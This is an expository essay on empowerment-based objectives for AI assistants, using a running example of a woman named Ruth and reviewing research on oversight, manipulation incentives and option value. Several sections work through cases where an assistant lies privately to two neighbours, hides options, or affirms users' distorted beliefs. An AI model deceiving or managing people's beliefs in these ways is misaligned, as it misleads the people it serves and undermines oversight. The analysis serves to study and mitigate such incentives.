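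Suppose the observer sees Ruth type last month's code. She may want to get in and believe that the old code works, or she may want to stay out and know that it doesn't. For any reward function $R$, some planner fits the evidence, because a planner can ignore $R$ and always produce the behaviour that the observer saw. An AI that acts on the wrong reward function can do great harm. Whatever the AI does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

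The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
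- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

A realistic explanation has to add details. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person's errors would include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They do show that simplicity can't distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

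Computing capability-based power doesn't require knowing what Ruth wants, but it does require her goal-conditioned policy, which is a planner, and her behaviour shows only what that planner produces for the goals she actually has. Suppose the list has three goals, one for being in each room at nine o'clock, and she goes to the study every evening. That behaviour fits both a Ruth who goes wherever she wants to be, who scores $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and a Ruth who would go to the study out of habit whatever she wanted, who scores 0.

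### Assume, ask or test

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the AI some of the assumptions that people use to judge what others want and where they go wrong. People often agree in these judgments, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions." Reddy and colleagues relied on one when they gave players a landing site and assumed that the players were trying to reach it. In a simulation, a rival method that had to learn goals and beliefs at the same time beat chance but did much worse than theirs.

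Outside a laboratory, the assistant has no list of what people are trying to do. It can still safely assume some goals. For example, a person who types a code into a locked door nearly always wants it to open. It is much harder to tell what someone scrolling through a page of mortgage offers wants.

The assistant could also ask Ruth. If it asks whether she knows the code, she will say yes, because she is sure of the old one. If it asks what the code is, her answer will reveal the mistake. Answers are behaviour too, so the argument about planners applies to them, but the assistant only has to make the modest assumption that Ruth is trying to tell the truth. Questions about values are less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

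If Ruth hasn't heard of the heating refund, she will learn that it exists when the assistant asks her about it. That is fine when the aim is to help her, but it means the assistant can't measure unawareness directly without ending it.

The last two columns of the refund table describe a test in which somebody changes what Ruth knows or what help she has, then sees what she does. A practice keypad that never locks her out would show which code she types. But a household with 100 options and four people would need up to 400 such tests, and the results would go out of date. Some choices also can't be fully rehearsed, such as a 25-year mortgage. The assistant would have to save its questions and tests for options that matter a lot and are easy to get wrong.

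### What does she think the assistant has done?

Some of the relevant beliefs are about the assistant itself. Ruth can use a labelled button only if she believes the assistant will obey it. The closest theory comes from research on human feedback, where developers train an AI on people's ratings of its behaviour. In one early case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and by approving, they trained it to do the wrong thing.

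Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. They think people judge behaviour by a few broad features and don't assign probabilities to every detailed course of events. In their model, a rating is

$$G(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega\, R_\omega$$

where $\epsilon(o)_\omega$ is how strongly the evaluator believes that feature $\omega$ is present after observing $o$, and $R_\omega$ is how much they value it.

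Take two features, "the hand has grasped the ball" and "the hand is near the ball". If the evaluator believes that both are fully present in every video and always gives 5 points, their values add up to 5, but nobody can tell from her ratings how much each is worth. If she then gives 0 to a video in which the hand is near the ball but clearly empty, nearness is worth 0 and grasping is worth 5. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features she believes are present vary enough to cover those the environment allows. An assistant would therefore learn more from evaluators who saw several kinds of success and failure than from many ratings of the same scene.

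This calculation takes the evaluator's beliefs as given and works out her values. An AI computing an option measure has to find out what those beliefs are. Lang and Forré accept that nobody could write down a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea.

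### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

The largest search for mistaken beliefs in actual AI use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

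By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, regardless of how many options he has. This is almost the reverse of empowerment in the technical sense.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

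| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

In some of the severe cases, the assistant confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. The assistant more often endorsed what people already believed than invented something false. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs alone would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

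Users also gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than average. Approval is easy to collect, but it would mislead an assistant that used it in place of evidence of what people understand.

The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. The method would miss Ruth's refund, because she has never heard of it and wouldn't bring it up, so her transcript would contain no false belief to flag.

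They also chose not to count most losses of skill. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered by their definition, unless the lost skill was needed to see reality accurately or to act on one's values. That makes sense for a study of distorted judgment, but a measure of usable options has to count such losses. If the satellite signal fails, the person can still physically travel home but no longer knows the way. As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest including in the world model a small chance at each step that the assistant stops working. The score then gives some weight to what people could do without it.

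### Ten billion sequences

An assistant with a perfect model of Ruth would still have to calculate her score. For empowerment, a choice of 10 actions at each of 10 steps gives $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, possible sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take just under three hours. For 20 steps, it would take about three million years.

Reachability is easier to compute if the person can see everything relevant. The best way to continue then depends only on the current state, so the calculation can start from the last step and work backwards, storing one number for each state. If each action has one certain result, a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps takes about 100,000 small calculations.

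This shortcut doesn't work when a person has only partial knowledge, because what she should do next depends on what she has seen. If Ruth sees one of two things after each action, a ten-step plan needs an instruction for each of 1,023 possible histories. With 10 actions to choose from each time, there are $10^{1023}$ plans.

Complexity theory describes how hard such problems become as they grow. One such problem is to decide whether someone with partial knowledge has a plan that reaches a goal with at least a given probability within a limited number of steps. This problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can follow one possible course of events at a time and then reuse the memory for the next. In Ruth's case, it would store only ten steps at once but would have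 to go through about 10 trillion courses of events. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

Planning is harder for teams. Suppose Ruth and a neighbour share a goal, but they see different things and can't always talk. Alone, Ruth could decide what to do next after each new observation. In a team, her best action depends on what her neighbour has seen and will therefore do, so they have to settle both complete plans in advance. Over 30 steps with two possible observations at each, each person's plan would need about a billion instructions. Planning for such teams is *NEXP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve all problems of this kind in time that grows only moderately with their size.

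A still harder question, from the logics of ability, is whether a group has strategies that are certain to work when each member can act only on what they know. If the members remember everything they have seen and there is no time limit, the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. This is because members with unlimited memories and private information can be made to imitate any computer program step by step. An algorithm that could always determine what the group can achieve could therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

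### What approximation can do

These results describe the worst cases, and ordinary cases often have structure that makes the calculation easier. If Ruth can try codes without penalty, her knowledge at any moment is the set of codes she hasn't ruled out, and there are about $10^{3010}$ such sets. But if the remaining codes are all equally likely, only their number matters, which leaves 10,000 cases. For groups, a limit on time or memory makes the question decidable again because the number of possible plans becomes finite, though the calculation may still be far too slow.

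Capability-based power depends only on the plan Ruth would follow, so the assistant doesn't have to search for her best plan. Ruth can't solve PSPACE-complete problems in her head, so a realistic model of her should take fairly little compute to run. The assistant can simulate her pursuing a goal 1,000 times and count the successes. The standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many states the world has. If each of the 500 bottles in the wine shop is a goal, this takes 500,000 simulations for each action the assistant is considering. More simulations reduce the random error but don't correct errors in the model of Ruth.

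The assistant still has to plan its own behaviour. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham compute everything exactly only for small worlds in which no situation can recur. For larger ones, they train the assistant in two phases. It first learns how people would act for each goal, then learns people's power and its own policy together. They expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because the assistant's policy and people's power depend on each other.

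Heitzig and Potham's idea of making every state a goal also offers a shortcut, because the assistant no longer has to add up the goals one by one. If Ruth moves towards each goal one state at a time, her power satisfies

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')}$$

where $P(s' \mid s)$ is her chance of getting to $s'$ next if that is where she is trying to go. Suppose she faces two branches that each split into two more, which makes seven states. She takes the branch she wants 90% of the time, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting. A final state has the value 1, each middle state has $1 + 2 \times 0.81 = 2.62$, and the start has $1 + 2 \times 0.81 \times 2.62 \approx 5.24$. Her power is $\log_2 5.24 \approx 2.39$ bits, compared with $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ if she never slipped.

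The shortcut saves computation by assuming that Ruth knows some things she may not know. The formula picks the next state on the way to each goal and tests only whether she can reach it. If the code to the study is on a slip of paper in the kitchen drawer, the formula treats going to the drawer as her next step, whether or not she knows about the slip.

### One person, three predictions

A model of a fallible person may not even give a single answer. Heitzig and Potham show this with an example that has two states and two actions. In everyday terms, Ruth has a houseplant. Each day she either waters it, which earns her a point and keeps it alive, or neglects it, and it dies for good. The more watering is worth to her, the more likely she is to do it. But its worth depends on whether she will keep watering the plant later. If $p$ is her daily chance of watering the plant and $Q$ is what watering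 it is worth, then with a discount factor of 0.99,

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta Q}}$$

With $\beta = 0.275$, three pairs of values satisfy both equations.

| Daily chance of watering | Worth of watering (points) | Chance that the plant survives a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 3.6 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 6.3 | 32% |
| Almost 1 | Almost 100 | Almost 100% |

Heitzig and Potham report chances of about 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72 for this case, but only the last comes close to solving the equations as they state them. They are right that there are three solutions and that each is a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Ruth expects to forget the plant soon, it isn't worth much effort today, so she does soon forget it. Expecting to look after it for months makes it worth much more effort, and so she keeps looking after it.

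The example gives her a point every day, whereas their measure counts each goal only once, so the example doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice. They considered starting from a person who chooses at random and following the solution as $\beta$ rises, but the solution can disappear along the way. A deadline restores a single answer. If the plant will die after 100 days anyway, watering it on the last day is worth exactly one point, and the assistant can work backwards from there. For the early days, this gives a chance of about 0.73, the most pessimistic of the three. That answer depends on the deadline, so the assistant would have to look at how Ruth treats her other plants to find out whether it is true of her.

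## Would an AI scored on usable options inform people or manage their beliefs?

An assistant can usually change Ruth's beliefs more easily than it can change her flat. Once her beliefs affect the score, the assistant can raise it by talking to her, and false statements can sometimes work as well as true ones. The relevant beliefs are about which options exist and what actions do, not about what is worth wanting.

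### What a physical count rewards

In the keypad example, telling Ruth the code to the study doesn't raise any of the physical scores, and telling her a wrong code doesn't lower them. An assistant guided by these scores therefore has no reason of its own to label buttons, explain the boiler or promise how it will respond to a request, because these all work by changing what Ruth knows. It also gains nothing directly from lying to her.

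Ruth's beliefs start to affect the score if the assistant predicts what she will do, because they affect where she goes and therefore her later options. A warning about ice on the steps may save her from a broken leg. But her one-step empowerment is higher in the hall than in the study, so the assistant could also keep it high by falsely telling her that the study has wet paint.

Capability-based power gives the assistant a direct reason to inform her, because telling her the right code raises her power and telling her a wrong one doesn't. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant with this objective to share useful information, reduce uncertainty and teach skills. But they call this an intuition, and their formal result about what people know covers only commitments.

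The assistant can also raise a person's score by doing things for them instead of teaching them. If it promises to open the study whenever Ruth asks, and always keeps the promise, she scores 1 bit without learning the code. If the assistant is out of order 5% of the time, she scores only $\log_2(1 + 0.95^2) \approx 0.93$ bits from the promise, slightly less than if it told her the code. The incentive to teach can therefore depend on how often the assistant expects to be unavailable.

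### Shorter menus and simpler worlds

An assistant can also raise capability-based power by taking options away. For the error-prone diner with $\beta = 3$, cutting a menu from 100 dishes to 19 raises power from 1.51 to 2.40 bits. But if she is equally likely to want any of the 100 dishes, her overall chance of getting the one she wants falls from 17% to 10%, because 81 of them are gone. The score still rises because the metric gives extra weight to reliability. With $\zeta = 1$, which removes that weight, the cut would lower the score.

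The same preference for reliability can reduce variety. Suppose Ruth shops at a street market where she has a 50% chance of finding each of six things she might want. Counting only those six goals, her power is $\log_2(6 \times 0.5^2) \approx 0.58$ bits. A kiosk that always stocks two of the six would give her 1 bit, so an assistant maximizing her power would replace the market with the kiosk if it could. If she is equally likely to want any of the six, her chance of finding what she wants would fall from 50% to 33%.

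Heitzig and Potham also let $\beta$ vary with the situation and note that this gives the assistant a reason to steer people into situations where they choose better. It might wait until Ruth has slept before asking her about the mortgage. It might also keep her to familiar routines where she rarely makes mistakes.

### Two neighbours and a snowy path

The incentive to mislead people about one another is more troubling. Heitzig and Potham constructed a two-person dilemma in which false beliefs raise the pair's combined success, and its numbers fit an everyday case. Snow has blocked the path Ruth shares with her neighbour Omar, and both want to catch the morning train. Shovelling takes time, and anyone who stays inside can use the path the other clears. Each cell gives Ruth's chance of catching the train, then Omar's.

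| | Omar shovels | Omar stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth shovels | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
| Ruth stays in | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

If Ruth thinks Omar will stay in, she should shovel, because 1/3 is better than 1/6. If she thinks he will shovel, she should stay in and be sure of her train. Omar faces the same choice. If each knows what the other will do, exactly one of them shovels.

Now the assistant tells each of them, privately and falsely, that the other is staying in. Both go out to shovel. Each thinks their chance of catching the train is 1/3, but it is actually 3/4.

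To compare this with the alternatives, we need a score for two people. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power scores $I_h$ in a way that gives most weight to whoever has least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The table uses $\xi = 1$ and $\zeta = 2$, and counts catching the train as each person's only goal.

| What Ruth and Omar believe | Ruth's chance | Omar's chance | Combined score (bits) |
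|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly, that Ruth will shovel and Omar won't | 0.33 | 1 | −3.32 |
| Correctly, that the other shovels 40% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| That a coin toss will decide who shovels | 0.67 | 0.67 | −2.17 |
| Falsely, that the other is staying in | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.83 |

The lie also scores higher if we add up the two chances, so the result doesn't depend on how the score weights people. But the lie hurts Omar, who was certain to get his train in the first row and now has a 3/4 chance.

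Honest methods do almost as well as the lie. The coin toss works because neither person gains by going against the result. Private advice does slightly better. Suppose that a quarter of the time the assistant tells both people to shovel, and otherwise it tells only one of them, chosen at random. It explains this scheme beforehand but tells each person only their own instruction. When Ruth is told to shovel, there is a 40% chance that Omar is shovelling too, so she would do no better by staying in. Each of them catches the train about 69% of the time, and neither has a false belief. A binding agreement would do as well as the lie. If both left a deposit that they would lose by staying in, both would shovel and each would have a 3/4 chance of catching the train.

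Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's combined power. The best argument against it on the measure's own terms is that the lie is hard to repeat. Once Ruth and Omar see each other on the path, neither will believe the assistant tomorrow, even if it has something true and useful to tell them. A far-sighted assistant would take that loss into account, but it would also gain by keeping them from finding out.

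### A falsehood that makes itself true

In a different case that looks similar, a fallen tree blocks the road, and Ruth and Omar both need to be at work by nine. If both try to move the tree, each has a 90% chance of arriving on time. Someone who tries alone has a 10% chance, and someone who walks the long way round has a 50% chance whatever the other does. Each expects the other to walk, so both walk.

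The assistant tells each of them that the other is going to the tree. Neither is going when it says this. But going to move the tree is worthwhile for either person if they think the other is more than 50% likely to come, so both go, and what the assistant said comes true.

Learning what Omar was really doing would change Ruth's mind in the snow, but at the tree it would give her another reason to stay. The assistant can also get the same result there honestly by saying, "If I tell you both to come, I expect you both will." A forecast that affects what it predicts can be accurate if the forecaster takes that effect into account. No such forecast works in the snow, because Ruth would stay in if she believed Omar would shovel.

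### Which falsehoods raise which score?

Subjective empowerment, which uses only Ruth's own beliefs, rewards a much wider range of falsehoods than capability-based power does. Suppose Ruth wants to reach a shop that closes at half past five. She tends to leave late and has a 60% chance of getting there in time. If the assistant convinces her that the shop closes at five, her chance rises to 90%. In both cases, she is confident that she will arrive in time.

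| What the assistant does | Change in physical empowerment | Change in subjective empowerment | Change in capability-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Ruth the right code | 0 | +1 bit | +1 bit |
| Convinces her of a wrong code | 0 | +1 bit | about 0 |
| Tells her that the code she trusts no longer works | 0 | −1 bit | about 0 |
| Convinces her that the shop closes early | 0 | 0 | +0.41 bits |

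The assistant could also raise the belief-based score by inventing any number of options. If it persuaded her that the keypad accepts 1,024 codes, each of which brings a different meal to the door, her subjective empowerment would be 10 bits even though none of the codes would bring a meal.

Capability-based power rewards a falsehood only if it helps people attain goals on the list. This excludes most flattering illusions, but not the false early closing time. Ruth may be grateful for it, as some people are for a clock they have set ten minutes fast. She may also miss half an hour of browsing, which lowers the score only if browsing until closing time is one of the goals. The assistant could also be wrong that a lie will help Ruth, and it would have the same reason to tell it as if it were right.

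### Withholding information from someone you want to help

An assistant can also affect beliefs by leaving things out. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant want the same outcome, but at first only the person knows what it is. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games where each player sees only part of the world, to find out whether a perfectly well-meaning assistant would ever hide something from the person.

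They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but tell the person more. One signal tells the person more than another if someone with the first could produce the second by discarding detail or adding noise, but not the other way round.

Often the assistant does best by revealing everything. In one example, it installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected value is −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation has succeeded, and the expected value is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere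 with what the person observes if both act optimally.

An assistant with private information may need to hide some options from a person to help her. Suppose she asks for a list of ten versions of a program. Some aren't available, and some of the available ones won't work with her other software. Only the assistant knows which ones will work, and it can't send her a message. Its best policy is to hide every available version that won't work, so that any version she picks from the list will work.

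Free information can't hurt somebody who makes decisions alone and makes them well, according to a well-known theorem. Emmons and colleagues reconcile the example with this theorem by asking whether the person knows the assistant's rule. If she knows that it removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also keep her probabilities in line with how often things turn out to be true, even while the assistant hides things, which is why they use the term "interference" and not "deception". Somebody who doesn't know the rule may conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

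If the assistant can talk to her freely, it no longer needs to hide anything to pass on what it knows. But Emmons and colleagues still expect interference in practice, because messages take time to read and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

They found a second motive in the assistant's wish to learn what the person wants. In their example, the assistant makes two similar computers look different so that her choice reveals which type she prefers. Measuring capability-based power doesn't require knowing her actual goals, so an assistant scored on it lacks this motive. But it still needs to know what she believes, and it could stage a false choice to find out, for instance by showing Ruth a fake keypad to see which code she types.

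The third motive comes from human error. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. If she reads a full manual, she learns which setting is better and by how much. If she reads a short summary, she learns only which is better, so she values the better setting at the average, 4. She chooses using a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$.

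| What she reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 87% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The lengths of the long and short documents do not affect the calculation. The summary helps because it hides cases in which she would otherwise choose carelessly, but little is at stake in those cases, so the gain in value is tiny. A score that counted only whether she chose the better setting would nonetheless rise from 87% to 98%. An assistant given that score could therefore have a stronger incentive to withhold information than one scored on how much each outcome was worth to her.

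### Can designers remove the incentive?

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. If Ruth gives Omar a 10% chance of shovelling and the assistant is certain that he will, the gap is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits by one standard measure, or 6.6 bits for the two of them. The lie gains only 0.34 bits over the coin toss, so a penalty of 0.06 per bit would make the assistant toss the coin.

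The penalty rewards agreement with the assistant, whether or not the assistant is right. If the assistant is wrong about Omar and Ruth is right, the assistant gains by talking her out of her belief. It can also lower the penalty by changing what Omar does. If Ruth expects him to stay in, the assistant can make her belief accurate by hiding his shovel. The penalty would also discourage the honest private advice, because Ruth doesn't know what the assistant told Omar. It covers only beliefs about other people, so designers would have to extend it to beliefs about codes and closing times.

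Another approach leaves the beliefs out of the assistant's calculation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the term *delicate state* for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. They score an action $a$ as

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state as it would have been under a default action $\bar a$, such as saying nothing. If Ruth's beliefs are the delicate state, the assistant calculates what would happen if it spoke but she went on believing whatever she would have believed anyway. It then has no incentive to change her mind.

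This removes the incentive to teach along with the incentive to deceive. Telling Ruth the right code earns the assistant no reward, because in the calculation she never learns it. The method may even remove the reward for real improvements. If the assistant replaces the keypad with an ordinary handle, Ruth benefits only because seeing the handle changes her beliefs. Designers would have to count what she sees for herself but exclude what the assistant tells her, and the assistant could still influence her beliefs by arranging what she sees.

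Farquhar and colleagues add that an assistant with no incentive to change a belief may still change it as a side effect. Their method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Ruth's belief about the code isn't stable, because she has only one try and a careless remark could make her lose access to the study. They also note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine the effects the method needs. Nobody can observe Ruth both hearing the remark and not hearing it, so the assistant would have to rely on a causal model of how she forms beliefs.

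A more recent proposal tracks beliefs explicitly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include the person's beliefs in the state of the system, alongside the outside world and the person's preferences. They argue that empowerment can't be judged from external states alone, because an assistant's actions also affect what people believe. One of their rules says that factual error must not be expected to grow from one step to the next:

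$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{err}(b_{t+1})\big] \le \text{err}(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is a belief at time $t$. For forecasts, they suggest measuring error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

The rule forbids the lie about the snow but allows the message about the tree. In the snow case, suppose Ruth and Omar each start out thinking, correctly, that the other shovels 40% of the time. Their average error is 0.24. After the lie, Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that Omar will shovel, and he does, so her error rises to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In the tree case, Ruth first thinks there is a 20% chance that Omar will come, but he isn't going to, so her error is 0.04. After the message, she thinks there is a 90% chance that he will come, and he does, so her error falls to 0.01.

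The assistant can stay silent under the rule as long as Ruth's error isn't growing, so it doesn't have to tell her about options she has never heard of. If the landlord changes the code and nobody tells her, her error grows, and the assistant breaks the rule even if it didn't know about the change. The rule may also forbid useful simplifications, because it applies to each belief separately. "Never touch the red knob" is safe advice for someone relighting a boiler, even if the red knob is occasionally the right one to turn.

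Kanwal and Tran limit the rule to beliefs that shape people's preferences, which would leave out most door codes. They acknowledge that the assistant has to infer people's beliefs, and that people can disagree about what counts as a factual error. Somebody also has to choose the standard of evidence. They present the framework as a sketch and haven't run experiments yet. When the rule is applied to beliefs about other people, it treats the snow and tree cases much as the penalty on belief gaps does, since both count against the lie and allow the message. The rule's advantage over the penalty is that it compares beliefs with evidence instead of with the assistant's own predictions.

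### Who decides what a person could understand?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the assistant should not decide how much Ruth can handle. Capability-based power requires that judgment, unlike a physical count, because the assistant's model of Ruth determines how long her menu should be and which explanations are worth giving.

A simulation by Emmons and colleagues shows how such a judgment can go wrong. A person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product. An assistant knows the second number for only some of them and can hide products before she chooses. Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant should hide more products when it knows more, and all but one when the person chooses almost at random.

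Suppose the assistant knows the second number for two products. If the person picks at random, hiding four products raises the average value of her choice from 1 to 1.21. But if she always takes the product with the highest number she can see, she would average 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding four lowers her average by about 0.12. If the assistant wrongly assumes she picks at random, it won't find out by watching her, because when only one product is left she will choose it either way.

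Heitzig and Potham describe a starker case, in which the assistant could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option now, but taking it would end nearly all the others. They calculate that a far-sighted assistant should give the pill to a person who can otherwise attain about 100 goals only if the chance of her taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to caution about the pill, but the same reasoning applies to a motorbike or a risky investment, where the assistant would be overruling competent adults because of a prediction about them.

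The objection is weaker against simplification itself, because every way of presenting options involves some. Somebody has to decide which bottles go at the front of the wine shop, and a novice facing 500 of them in no order wouldn't notice any extra freedom. It matters more whether she knows that someone has made a selection and whether she can undo it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they are withholding information and let users override this. With a button marked "show all 100 dishes", a short menu becomes a default that Ruth can reject, and if she uses the button, the assistant can learn that it has underestimated her.

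Such a button works only for people who can judge when they need it. If someone with dementia can't, a relative or a doctor has to decide how much the assistant should leave out. The button also doesn't help with teaching. If the assistant decides that Ruth would never follow an explanation of her mortgage, it won't offer one, and she has no list of the explanations it didn't give.

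## What happens to options that nobody has discovered yet?

Ruth can at least suspect that the assistant is keeping something from her, but some options are unknown to everybody. An assistant that counts only usable options has no reason to protect options that nobody has discovered.

In 1977, people searching a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico found a wild grass closely related to corn. Unlike farmed corn, it grows back every year, and it is immune to several major corn viruses. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use it to show what people can destroy without knowing. If a farmer had replaced the grass with a modern hybrid in 1976, plant breeders would have lost the chance to develop a perennial crop. But the options people could use at the time would have stayed the same, because nobody knew about this one.

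Reforms can become unavailable in the same way. Suppose the assistant rewrites the rules of Ruth's residents' association so that members can adopt only the twelve reforms already proposed. They can still adopt every reform that anyone has in mind, but they can no longer adopt a fairer way of sharing the heating bill that nobody has thought of yet.

Counting only usable options would also reward haste. Suppose the assistant is rewarded for turning a wild hillside into fields, and a botanist plans to survey the hillside next month. Ploughing before the survey doesn't lower the score, but ploughing afterwards may lower it a lot if the botanist has found useful plants. The assistant therefore does best to plough this week or keep the botanist away. Capability-based power helps only if the assistant's model predicts that somebody will find the plants.

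The best argument for keeping a physical count is that it avoids these problems. Relative reachability, calculated for people, falls when "wild grass on the hillside" becomes unreachable, whether or not anyone knows what the grass is good for. The assistant doesn't have to guess what people will discover, and it gains nothing by keeping them ignorant. If it protects a useless plant, somebody can still plough the hillside later, but nobody can bring back a useful plant that it has destroyed.

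In practice, the count protects only what the assistant's world model contains. If the model records the hillside as "scrub", the count protects the grass along with the rest of the scrub, but not if the model records only who owns the land.

### What is it worth to wait?

Economists have worked out what it is worth to keep something whose value is uncertain. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced what economists now call *quasi-option value*, the value of what you can learn by delaying a decision that you can't reverse.

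Suppose clearing a hillside earns £2 million now and £4 million later. Leaving it wild is worth £1 million now, and there is a 20% chance that one of its plants will later yield a drug worth £15 million. If none does, the wild hillside will be worth nothing more.

| Plan | Total if there is a drug (£m) | Total if there isn't (£m) | Expected total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
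| Keep it wild for good | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then clear it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, study the plants, then decide | 16 | 5 | 7.2 |

Someone who compares only the first two plans will clear the hillside. But waiting and studying the plants is worth £1.2 million more than clearing, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) uses "quasi-option value" for the value of learning if you preserve, which is the difference between the last two rows, £2.2 million. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead compares waiting with the better of the two immediate decisions, which gives £1.2 million.

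Fisher and Hanemann calculated a value for the Mexican grass from a simple model of the American corn market and invented probabilities. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any later benefit. Although the expected later benefits were about \$0.76 billion from preserving it and \$3.11 billion from developing it, the option value was still \$0.33 billion. Immediate development therefore made sense only if it would earn at least that much more than preservation in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", because people had already found the grass by then.

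This reasoning gives undiscovered options some weight, but less than a physical count does. If nobody will ever study the plants, the last row of the table disappears and clearing the hillside is the best plan. The OECD chapter likewise says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. According to the chapter, there are too few studies to say whether this is typical.

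### Can you keep options open without knowing why?

To calculate a quasi-option value, you need a list of what might happen and a probability for each item. But a person can have a consistent preference for keeping options open without giving such a list. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. They never prefer a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, and they may prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Under mild conditions, such people act as if they were uncertain about their future tastes, and they value a menu $x$ at

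$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

where $U(b,s)$ is how much they would enjoy dish $b$ if they turned out to have taste $s$. The formula adds up the best available result for each taste, much as an average of attainable utilities does for each goal.

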